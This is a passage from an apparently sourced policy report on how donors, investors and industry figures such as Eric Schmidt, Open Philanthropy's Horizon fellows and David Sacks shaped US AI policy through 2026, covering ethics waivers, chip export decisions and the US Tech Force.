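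| The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center should report to the defence secretary (2020) | Made it report to the deputy secretary, in the same act | RAND, whose 2019 review for Congress found that the centre lacked authority |
| Grants and a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories (2021) | Provided about $52.7 billion and a 25 percent credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Chip makers, their trade association, and the senators and representatives behind a June 2020 bill |

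The commission probably had little influence on the chip subsidies. The bill reached Congress nine months before the commission's final report, and Congress had authorised the grants by January 2021. Semiconductor companies also had strong reasons of their own to lobby for the grants.

The commission's influence on the research resource is harder to judge. Universities wanted the resource because they could not afford the computing power that companies had, and companies that rent out computing power, including Google and Amazon, stood to gain customers. The commission contributed a national-security argument that suited a defence bill, and it may well have sped up the task force, but several sponsors had their own reasons to support the idea.

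The commission's influence is most plausible in the change to who the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center reported to, since few outsiders cared about it. That change was also worth the least to an investor. The commission's most expensive request was to raise civilian AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026. That request had no comparable coalition behind it, and Congress did not provide the money.

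When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt, its chair, set up and funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, and at least 13 other staff left government to join the new group, with Bajraktari as chief executive, according to *Working the Refs*, a December 2022 report by the Tech Transparency Project. Bajraktari then joined the Commerce Department's AI advisory committee, while the new group's newsletter warned against rushing into national regulation of AI.

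### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

Schmidt also paid for people to work inside agencies. His philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, was legally a company, so it couldn't lend staff under the 1970 Act. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that ran a "talent hub" for government fellows. The Tech Transparency Project found that the federation placed at least 24 fellows in federal agencies.

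In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two OSTP employees. One was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator who asked the office for its records, quoted an internal email from August 2021 saying that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. After six weeks as a fellow, Aidinoff became the office's acting chief of staff and the outside funding stopped.

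Two other officials kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Schmidt chaired its board, and Eric Lander, then the OSTP director, had previously led it.

The office's lawyers had objected, and they urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, according to Winters. Rachel Wallace, the office's former general counsel, whom Lander had demoted, later filed a whistleblower complaint about the potential conflicts. The American Institute of Physics reported that a White House inquiry corroborated Wallace's separate complaint about how Lander treated staff, and that Lander resigned in February 2022.

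Schmidt Futures denied any undue influence in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022). The organisation said that it was one of 20 contributors to the talent hub, that a neutral party distributed the money, and that it had no control over appointments or policies. It also argued that the government had used pooled philanthropic money for staff for more than 25 years, and that OSTP had been short of funds for just as long.

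The Tech Transparency Project disputes the "one of 20" description. It found that Schmidt Futures led the effort to create the project that ran the hub, and that a fellow who also worked at Schmidt Futures disappeared from the federation's public list in the days around Politico's story. Grassley also cited Politico's finding that White House officials sometimes treated the two organisations as interchangeable. If officials who received the money thought of it as Schmidt's, routing it through a neutral party did little to stop them from wanting to please him.

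The project's evidence about policy is much weaker. For example, it points out that six fellows worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy and that Schmidt had invested in clean-energy start-ups, but he had invested in so many technologies that nearly any technical post in government would overlap with one of them. Neither the project nor Grassley identified a decision that a fellow had changed in Schmidt's favour. Schmidt Futures was right about that, although such a decision was harder to find because its structure did not require it to publish its grants.

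### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains people with expertise in AI and biotechnology and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Open Philanthropy is a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

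In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had one (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drawing up a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

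*Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separated two charges made by critics. One was that the fellows might sympathise with the large AI companies, because Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI. The other was that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from present harms, such as discrimination.

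The licensing plan shows how hard the first charge is to test. A licence would cost a small developer proportionately more than OpenAI, so the company had something to gain. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly asked for licensing in May 2023 at a hearing Blumenthal chaired, so the senator didn't need a fellow to hear about the idea. Congress had not enacted licensing by the end of that term.

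Later criticism concerned limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that one fellow had supported export-control work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched it at the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it. National-security conservatives also wanted such limits, and the first broad chip controls date from October 2022, when Horizon had barely started.

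Horizon's main safeguard is that the host office directs each fellow's work. The institute says that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for ideology. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Horizon takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. That undercuts the accusation by Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

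These safeguards would stop a donor from giving a fellow orders, but they have less effect on who applies. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to want an AI policy fellowship, and a host office chooses from the candidates Horizon has recruited and trained. The donors also decide which subjects get free staff. A senator can have an AI specialist at no cost but must pay for someone who knows housing law from the office budget.

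Horizon's supporters answer that Congress and the agencies would otherwise have hardly anyone who understands the technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Ethics and Public Service* cites an older figure that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into government. TechCongress also tries to fill this gap, and its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists it placed in congressional offices in 2026.

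Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's favourable review, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme remained in policy or public service. Supporters see this as a lasting gain in state capacity, while critics see it as a way for funders to gain lasting influence. The fellowship model also fits poorly with the 1970 Act. The personnel office tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to borrowed staff, and it requires the sending organisation to have employed them in a career position for at least 90 days. Some fellows may enter government by other routes, where these rules would not apply.

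The programme has grown quickly since the dispute. In a job advertisement from early 2026, *Senior Program Associate*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and announced 35 more for that year, its largest group yet. By July, when it was recruiting for 2027, Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

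### Shares, market position and beliefs

Schmidt's interest was partly financial, the kind that conflict-of-interest rules handle best. The rules were weak in this case because the commission's advice was too general to trigger them and the government kept Schmidt's disclosure secret.

Benefits to a company's market position are harder to police, because a rule such as a licensing requirement can strengthen that position without mentioning the company. Even after selling their shares, a former employee may still share the company's outlook and so favour such a rule.

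A funder's view of AI risk isn't a financial interest, and no recusal rule covers it. Stretton calls it a conflict of interest, but that stretches the term, since every foundation that pays for a policy fellowship has views on policy. The better objection is that one funder's view can become too common among the few people in Washington who understand the subject.

One person can also hold all three interests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named Schmidt and Moskovitz among the investors in its May 2021 funding round, when Schmidt still chaired the commission. Someone who believes AI is dangerous and owns part of a company that markets itself as careful can support strict rules for either reason.

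Belief and profit are easier to tell apart when they favour different policies. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have made the largest AI developers take precautions against catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. OpenAI opposed it, while the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored it. That is some evidence that the funder's network was not simply serving the companies, though it is little evidence about any individual fellow in Congress.

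Paying for its own experts would make Congress less dependent on one group of donors, which selling shares or recusing officials would not do. Congress had an in-house Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it cut off the office's budget of about $22 million a year. In 2023 Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million.

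## David Sacks and the President's science council

Eric Schmidt's commission could only make recommendations, and the government kept his financial disclosure secret. David Sacks worked in the White House, which published the waivers that let him advise on AI and cryptocurrency while he remained a partner in a venture capital firm with hundreds of technology investments. His case is therefore better evidence about concurrent service near the top of government, and about how much the person holding both jobs influenced the resulting policy.

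### A post built around a venture firm

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early years, founded the workplace software company Yammer and co-founded Craft Ventures in 2017. He hosted a fundraiser for Donald Trump in June 2024. Lai and Lowenkron reported that Trump chose him that December for a newly created post. By then, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to end what it called a crackdown on cryptocurrency. Sacks agreed with this programme, but Trump had announced it before choosing him, so it is not evidence of Sacks's influence.

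According to press reports from that month, the post was scaled back to suit him. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited reports that Sacks did not want to give up Craft or become a full-time employee, which would supposedly have required formal confirmation. The reports seem mistaken about confirmation, since White House advisers don't need it from the Senate. The obstacles to a full-time post were probably the ban on outside pay and the stricter disclosure rules. Sacks wrote on X that he would spend half his time in Washington and "50% in Silicon Valley staying on the cutting edge".

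A special government employee (SGE) may serve up to 130 days, just enough for half a working year. Sacks took no government salary, Craft could lawfully keep paying him, and his full financial disclosure stayed confidential.

### What the waivers allowed

Sacks still needed a waiver under section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the first one, on cryptocurrency, on 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Such matters affect a whole industry rather than named companies. The waiver therefore let Sacks help write rules for stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency, but not take part in an investigation of a company he partly owned.

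Before the waiver, Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of digital assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. He kept hard-to-sell stakes in private digital-asset companies through Craft. The memo put these stakes at under 3.8 percent of his investment assets and, applying the ordinary legal test, concluded that they were "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of his work.

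The percentage makes Sacks's stakes look smaller than they were. Fortune estimated his net worth at $2 billion, and if all of that were investments, 3.8 percent would be $76 million. Judging a stake by its owner's wealth makes some sense, because a billionaire may care less about a given sum than a civil servant would. But it also lets richer advisers keep larger stakes, and nobody outside the government could check Sacks's total because his disclosure form was not public.

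The second waiver covered AI and became public in June 2025. According to Axios (2025), the memo said that Sacks was selling his holdings in companies that build foundation models or run the largest data centres, such as xAI and Meta. He also sold Amazon shares. NPR found that he and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI (*Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025, carried by Michigan Public).

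The White House thus treated the companies that make large AI models as the source of the conflict, and the companies that build products on them as mostly harmless. That division makes sense for chip export rules, which affect a small sales-software company only indirectly, but much less sense for state AI laws. Colorado's AI act, for example, puts duties on businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs and loans, and many companies in a venture portfolio sell to such businesses.

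### The critics and the replies

The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments among Sacks's holdings, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The official filings classed 438 of the companies as software or hardware businesses, although they promoted themselves as AI companies, sold AI services or had AI in their names. The dispute over whether Sacks had shed his conflict of interest depends largely on how these companies are classified. He would appear to have sold nearly all his AI investments if only developers of large models counted as AI companies, but very few if the term covered any company whose business depends on AI.

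Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that worked "like a presidential pardon in advance". Months earlier, after reading the cryptocurrency waiver, she had called the arrangement "graft", as Loizos (2025) reported in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. The pardon comparison is fair to the extent that a valid waiver removes the criminal liability that section 208 would otherwise impose. "Graft" implies that Sacks used the post to enrich himself, which the waiver alone can't show.

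Warren's objections were mostly about procedure. Trump had fired the Senate-confirmed director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver, and Warren asked whether the office had supported the waiver. The memo said that the White House had consulted the office but that "ultimately, the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House.

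Sacks replied on his podcast, *All-In*, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He added that the ethics office had approved his waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. His spokeswoman told the Times that the office had decided which kinds of AI holdings he should sell, and a White House spokeswoman said he had dealt with any potential conflicts.

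Sacks's claim about the cost is believable. Full-time officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict can defer the capital gains tax, but the law excludes special government employees (SGEs) from that relief. He also gave up any later gains on what he sold. The claim that the ethics office approved the waivers is harder to accept, because the cryptocurrency memo mentions only consultation and the office has not published its advice.

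Neither point settles whether he gained overall, because that depends on what happened to the hundreds of stakes he kept. A company in Craft's portfolio could also benefit without any change in policy. In July 2025 Vultron, a start-up that sells AI software to government contractors, announced new funding from investors that included Craft. Association with a Craft partner in the White House is useful to such a company, even if he never intervenes on its behalf.

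In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025) accepted that Sacks and his friends would profit if he did his job well, and called this "probably a small price to pay" for competent advice. Sacks told Shontell that Washington had too many think-tank intellectuals with no feel for how the technology industry works. Both arguments assume a choice between experts with conflicts of interest and people who know nothing, when the White House could also have asked Sacks to sell more of his investments or hired a full-time specialist. Sacks's point about experience is still serious, because people who have built and funded technology companies know things that policy staff don't, and few of them will work full time for a government salary.

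Most critics focused on Sacks's investments, but Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR, "My bigger problem is his judgment." He argued that Sacks cared about the industry's growth and had no regard for public safety. This is an example of the shared-outlook mechanism. Sacks was already a well-known opponent of technology regulation when Trump chose him, so his advice may have been the same if he had held no investments.

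### The 130 days

In September 2025 Elizabeth Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other members of Congress asked in a letter whether Sacks had already used up his 130 days. According to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Warren's Senate office, his 130th day was 29 May if he had worked every calendar day from 20 January, or 25 July if he had worked every business day. They sent the letter on the 166th business day of the administration.

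These dates show only when he could have reached the limit. A person who worked half of the business days would have reached 83 by then. Because the limit covers any 365-day period, days from early 2025 also dropped out of the count in early 2026. The ethics office's guidance, which Elizabeth Warren's Senate office cites in the full letter, excludes only trivial tasks from the count, so an afternoon of phone calls to the Commerce Department would count as a full day.

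If Sacks had become a regular employee, section 209 would have applied to any pay from Craft for his government work. But an agency normally sets an employee's status in advance, based on an estimate of the days required, so someone who worked too many days by mistake would not automatically have committed a crime.

The White House published no log of the days Sacks worked, so nobody outside could check its count. The SEER Act, a bill Warren and Stansbury had introduced, would have settled much of this dispute by requiring the ethics office's agreement for such waivers and making his financial disclosure public.

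On 26 March 2026 Sacks said in a television interview that he had reached the end of his time as an SGE, Reuters reported. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official confirmed his departure, and adds that his 130 days were not consecutive. He had been in the post for 14 months. The public record is compatible both with the defence that he left when the law required it and with the criticism that he had taken part in almost every major AI decision of those 14 months on what was supposed to be a half-time schedule.

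### The council appointed in March 2026

Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) as co-chair with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Trump had announced in December 2024 that Sacks would lead the council. Warren addressed him as its chair in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in March 2025, a year before the council had any other members.

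On 25 March 2026, the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* listed the first 13 members:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell) |
| Software and internet companies | Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
| Investment and cryptocurrency | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Fred Ehrsam (co-founder of Coinbase), David Friedberg (investor and co-host of *All-In*) |
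| Nuclear and fusion power | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| University research | John Martinis (physicist and Nobel laureate) |

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes such appointments, counts 12 of the 13 members as executives or investors with significant interests in AI. Even Martinis has co-founded a quantum computing company. The council has more scientific training than that count suggests, since Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard hold doctorates in engineering or physics, but no member comes from medicine, biology or climate science. The White House said the council would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, yet its first members include no labour economist and no one from a trade union.

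President Biden named 30 people to his council in September 2021, including 20 members of the national academies. The Nobel-winning chemist Frances Arnold was one of the co-chairs. Su sat on both Biden's council and Trump's, and Biden's also included Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, along with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Phil Venables of Google Cloud. Technology companies had a minority of the seats on Biden's council and mostly sent senior technical staff. On Trump's council the industry has almost all the seats, and several members own very large stakes in the companies they lead. Huang or Ellison could gain or lose billions from a policy that affects their companies, far more than the bonus an adviser such as Dally can lose.

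Trump's first-term council was also mainly corporate, with one academic among the seven members he named in 2019, so the current council's makeup probably reflects his preferences more than Sacks's influence.

Judges have rarely enforced the legal requirement that advisory committees balance viewpoints. Sacks's move from the White House staff to the council also put him under the looser waiver test.

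The council has had little visible part in AI policy since then. The March announcement promised more members, up to 24 in total, and details of a first meeting "in the near future". In late October the council's official page, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), still described its mission and listed its first members. Biden's council, by comparison, published reports on subjects including semiconductor research, patient safety and the use of AI in science. In October 2026 Trump asked a new task force, rather than the council, for a report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

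### The AI diffusion rule

Judging Sacks's influence requires guessing what the administration would have done without him. His part in the withdrawal of the diffusion rule is the easiest of the three main cases to judge.

The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, to take effect that May. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to bar sales to countries under arms embargoes, including China. The administration intended the caps to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied states.

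Nvidia and Oracle criticised the rule before it was final, and Microsoft asked for looser treatment of the middle group. Republican senators urged the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw it. Governments in the middle group objected to being ranked below their neighbours. But Anthropic wanted the controls kept and tightened. Sacks argued that the rule would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, and on 13 May 2025 he told an investment forum in Riyadh that the administration was dropping it. The Commerce Department announced the decision the same day, two days before companies had to comply.

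Dropping the rule benefited chip makers, cloud companies and countries that wanted to build data centres. Sacks may also have gained a little, since the Revolving Door Project says he held an investment in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. But the rule would very probably have been dropped without him. It was a Biden rule with a compliance date four months into a Trump presidency, and some of the country's largest companies and several of the president's allies wanted it dropped.

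Sacks more plausibly influenced what came next. The department promised a replacement rule, but over the rest of 2025 the administration negotiated chip sales country by country. With a different adviser, it might have kept a simpler set of caps. But case-by-case deals also suited Trump's way of negotiating, so even here Sacks was pushing in a direction the president already favoured.

### Chips for the Gulf and China

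The first of those deals was with the United Arab Emirates. The Revolving Door Project says Sacks negotiated the May 2025 agreement, which allowed the country to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies. The Emirati government wanted the chips, Nvidia wanted the sales, and OpenAI and Oracle planned to use a new data centre there. Officials who worried that the technology might reach China wanted stricter conditions.

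Sacks's role is clearer here than it was with the diffusion rule, because he helped settle the terms. But Trump was visiting the Gulf that week to announce investments, and a chip deal was an obvious thing to offer. The Biden administration had already allowed Microsoft to work with an Emirati AI company, so some sales would have gone ahead under almost any adviser, though their scale might have been different.

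The Revolving Door Project also points out that the agreement came weeks after an Emirati-controlled fund had put $2 billion into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. If that money affected the agreement, it did so through the president's interests, which makes Sacks's investments a weaker explanation. The timing alone doesn't show that it had any effect. Initial sales were also much smaller than the headline figure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

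Policy on China changed direction several times while Sacks was in office. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Huang met Trump in July, and the ban ended soon afterwards. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

Sacks publicly defended these sales, arguing that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are less dangerous than those who buy from Huawei and fund its improvement. He also worked against bills in Congress that would have restricted exports, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). One was Senator Banks's proposal to give American buyers priority, which Congress left out of that year's defence act. The Times estimated in its investigation that these and other changes could bring Nvidia as much as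 $200 billion in new sales.

Much of that has not arrived. By July 2026 China had blocked its companies from buying the chips, according to the Revolving Door Project. It is also unclear how much Sacks influenced the decision. Huang could reach the president directly, and the administration was trying to settle a trade dispute with China while constantly worrying about Chinese supplies of rare-earth metals. The April ban is hard to explain if Sacks had decisive influence over chip policy, unless he agreed with the ban at the time. The record shows at most that he gave the president a national-security argument for sales that Nvidia wanted for commercial reasons. That argument may have been valuable to Nvidia, because the prospect of higher revenue for the company would be unlikely to persuade a senator who was worried about the Chinese military.

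### The push to override state AI laws

Sacks's influence is most plausible in the campaign against state AI laws, because he kept pushing after others had lost. By late 2025, more than 100 state laws regulated AI, most of them dealing with deepfakes or disclosure of how AI systems work. According to NPR, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for a single federal rule, arguing that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China.

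The administration backed a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025 but was defeated in Congress, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the president's main tax and spending bill. Supporters tried again in the autumn with the defence act and failed.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and Sacks and Kratsios to draft a proposal for a national law. The Revolving Door Project describes Sacks as the order's author. NPR reported that the White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, so the order probably did not just put Trump's existing policy in writing. Members of both parties and prominent supporters of the president opposed the order, including Bannon, who had lobbied against Sacks's policies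 at Trump's Florida club.

The order clearly benefited the companies that had lobbied for it and Andreessen, who publicly called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer" and joined Sacks's council three months later. Craft's portfolio also stood to gain. Without Sacks, the order might well have come later or been weaker. Lobbyists would still have wanted it, and Republicans in Congress had drafted versions, but none had his access to the president or his willingness to raise the matter again after being refused.

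The executive order's effect is smaller than the debate over it suggests, because it can't cancel state laws. Only Congress or a court can do that, so its effect depends on lawsuits and on whether states hold back for fear of them.

### Influence after leaving

A fourth episode is more direct evidence of influence than any of these three, and it happened after Sacks had left the White House staff. In May 2026 Trump postponed a new order on AI that he had been about to adopt. Officials told The Daily Beast that Sacks had talked him out of it. One of them said that Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the order too weak, and that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was "caught in the middle". The sources were anonymous and belonged to one side of the dispute, but they describe the president changing his decision straight after a conversation,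 and public reporting rarely gives stronger evidence of cause.

Sacks's seat on PCAST did not make this advice any more open to scrutiny, because the advisory committee law does not cover a phone call between one member and the president.

His departure is also a rough test of his earlier influence. Within three months, in June 2026, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that amounted to a licensing regime and led the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks had argued against such a regime for years, and he might have prevented it if he had still been working in the White House every week.

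But the technology had changed as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with him. The government had relied on Sacks's view that the risks were exaggerated, but it might have reacted the same way to a new, more alarming model with or without him.

### Who has run AI policy since

Sacks's closest colleague, Sriram Krishnan, left soon after him. Krishnan, who had come to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, announced his exit in June 2026. He gave no reason but said he wanted to help with the large challenges that AI poses for the country, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*. Dean Ball, an adviser who had helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025, had left in the summer of 2025.

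Axios described the people who took over that June as a loose group of cabinet members and aides. Lutnick handled export controls and talks with foreign governments. Bessent dealt with banks and the operators of critical infrastructure, and clashed with Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks's work against state AI laws. Cairncross's head of policy was also about to leave, which would further reduce the White House's technical expertise.

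Susie Wiles, the chief of staff and a political strategist by trade, coordinated them. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Wiles the White House's undisputed AI wrangler for the eight months before November 2026, roughly the period since Sacks left. The White House had taken much of its AI knowledge from two investors, one on a half-time contract, and had no comparable specialists of its own to replace them when they left.

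In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Later that month Trump announced that the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

On 4 October Trump set up what he called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that he "effectively becomes the administration's AI czar". Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, among the members. Two other members came to government from the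 technology industry. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was an executive at Uber, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

Sacks is also a member of the AI task force, alongside the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Unlike Sacks in his 2025 post, the group's leader is a full-time, Senate-confirmed official who is subject to the ordinary ban on outside pay.

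The group was to report to Trump and Wiles, but Wiles left a month later. On 6 November, the White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026) announced her successor, a long-serving adviser best known for immigration policy. Two days later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently begun answering informally to a White House office. The task force has 120 days to set out the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them, so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

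## The US Tech Force: employees on leave from technology companies

Other parts of the government besides the White House were also short of technical staff in 2026. Almost 20,000 technology workers had left federal jobs the year before, under the Trump administration's cuts, according to the Nextgov/FCW trade news report *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 16,500, based on federal personnel data for IT roles alone. The Internal Revenue Service lost at least 2,000 technologists, about a quarter of its IT staff. Across the whole government, 386,826 people left between January 2025 and January 2026, only about 17,000 of them through formal layoffs, according to Rogelberg's *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector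 workforce* (2026).

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, led much of the cutting. On his first day back in office, Trump made the US Digital Service, the engineering unit set up after the HealthCare.gov rescue, the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). DOGE's official purpose was to improve technology, but its staff mostly worked on shrinking agencies and gaining access to their data. Musk worked there until the end of May 2025 as a special government employee (SGE), the same status Sacks held, which let him keep running his companies.

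Several technical teams closed within months. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, dismantled 18F, an in-house consultancy that helped other agencies build and buy software. Musk had already posted on X that the group had been "deleted", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*. The Social Security Administration closed its technology office, and the Defense Digital Service shut after mass resignations.

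Trump had campaigned on a smaller bureaucracy, so large staff cuts would probably have come without Musk. The fate of the technical units is harder to explain without him, because DOGE took over one of them and he announced the end of another before the agency acted. These events don't show whether his companies gained. In May 2025 three senators asked the Justice Department to examine possible conflicts of interest among DOGE staff at the Treasury and the consumer finance regulator, according to *Warren, Reed, Wyden Urge Justice Department* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. That request concerned decisions at those two agencies, and closing a government software team would be a very indirect way to benefit Musk's car company.

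### A thousand recruits on two-year terms

On 15 December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force to bring technologists into government. OPM had carried out many of the cuts for DOGE. To help expand the programme, it brought back its former chief of staff, Amanda Scales, who had earlier headed recruitment at Musk's AI company, xAI.

The first cohort was to have 1,000 members, mostly early-career engineers, serving for up to two years. They join at GS-14, the second-highest of the 15 grades on the main federal pay scale, and earn between $150,000 and $200,000. An older fellowship for young technologists, the US Digital Corps, starts people at GS-9 and about $86,000 in Washington. OPM tests and screens applicants, but the agencies must hire them and fund their positions. According to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, the agencies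 use a procedure called Schedule A that skips the usual ranking of candidates, and the teams report directly to agency heads.

The 29 partner companies OPM named at the launch included Google's public-sector arm, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which build AI models, along with Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Palantir. Nine more joined in June 2026, including Scale AI and Cisco. Anthropic is on neither list. The partners offer training, promise to consider former Tech Force members for jobs, and nominate their own employees for government service.

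The unusual part of the programme is OPM's plan to recruit more than 100 engineering managers, nominated by the partner companies, to lead the young recruits. Each manager takes unpaid leave, becomes a full-time federal employee on a government salary, and can return to the old job afterwards. Managers remain employed by their company throughout and don't have to sell their shares. The 1970 law on borrowed staff doesn't allow agencies to borrow from companies, so the Tech Force hires the managers outright.

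Hiring has been slow. About 10 recruits had started by late May 2026 and about 60 by June. In November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at "just about 500 engineers", half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor did not separate managers from fellows, but the managers are probably a small minority. In May only about 15 managers were waiting for a placement, and the first to start, whose company OPM didn't name, began work at OPM in June.

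The recruits work mostly on old computer systems and on bringing AI into agencies. OPM's own fellows were to look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. The Pentagon, the Treasury and the health department have presented Tech Force projects at the White House, and the Pentagon and NASA have set up their own branches, called War Force and NASA Force. The Treasury has lost nearly 2,200 IT staff since January 2025 and "has leaned in very heavily" on the programme, a senior official said in FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026).

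Five hundred people are about 2.5 percent of the 20,000 who left, and their jobs end after two years. Kupor argues that the government already needed younger staff, since half its workers are within ten years of retirement age. But the cuts made the shortage of younger staff worse. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, told reporters that the share of federal workers under 30 had fallen from 8.9 to 7.9 percent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). A House bill introduced in November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, as Newhouse reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (2026).

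### The Justice Department's opinion on company shares

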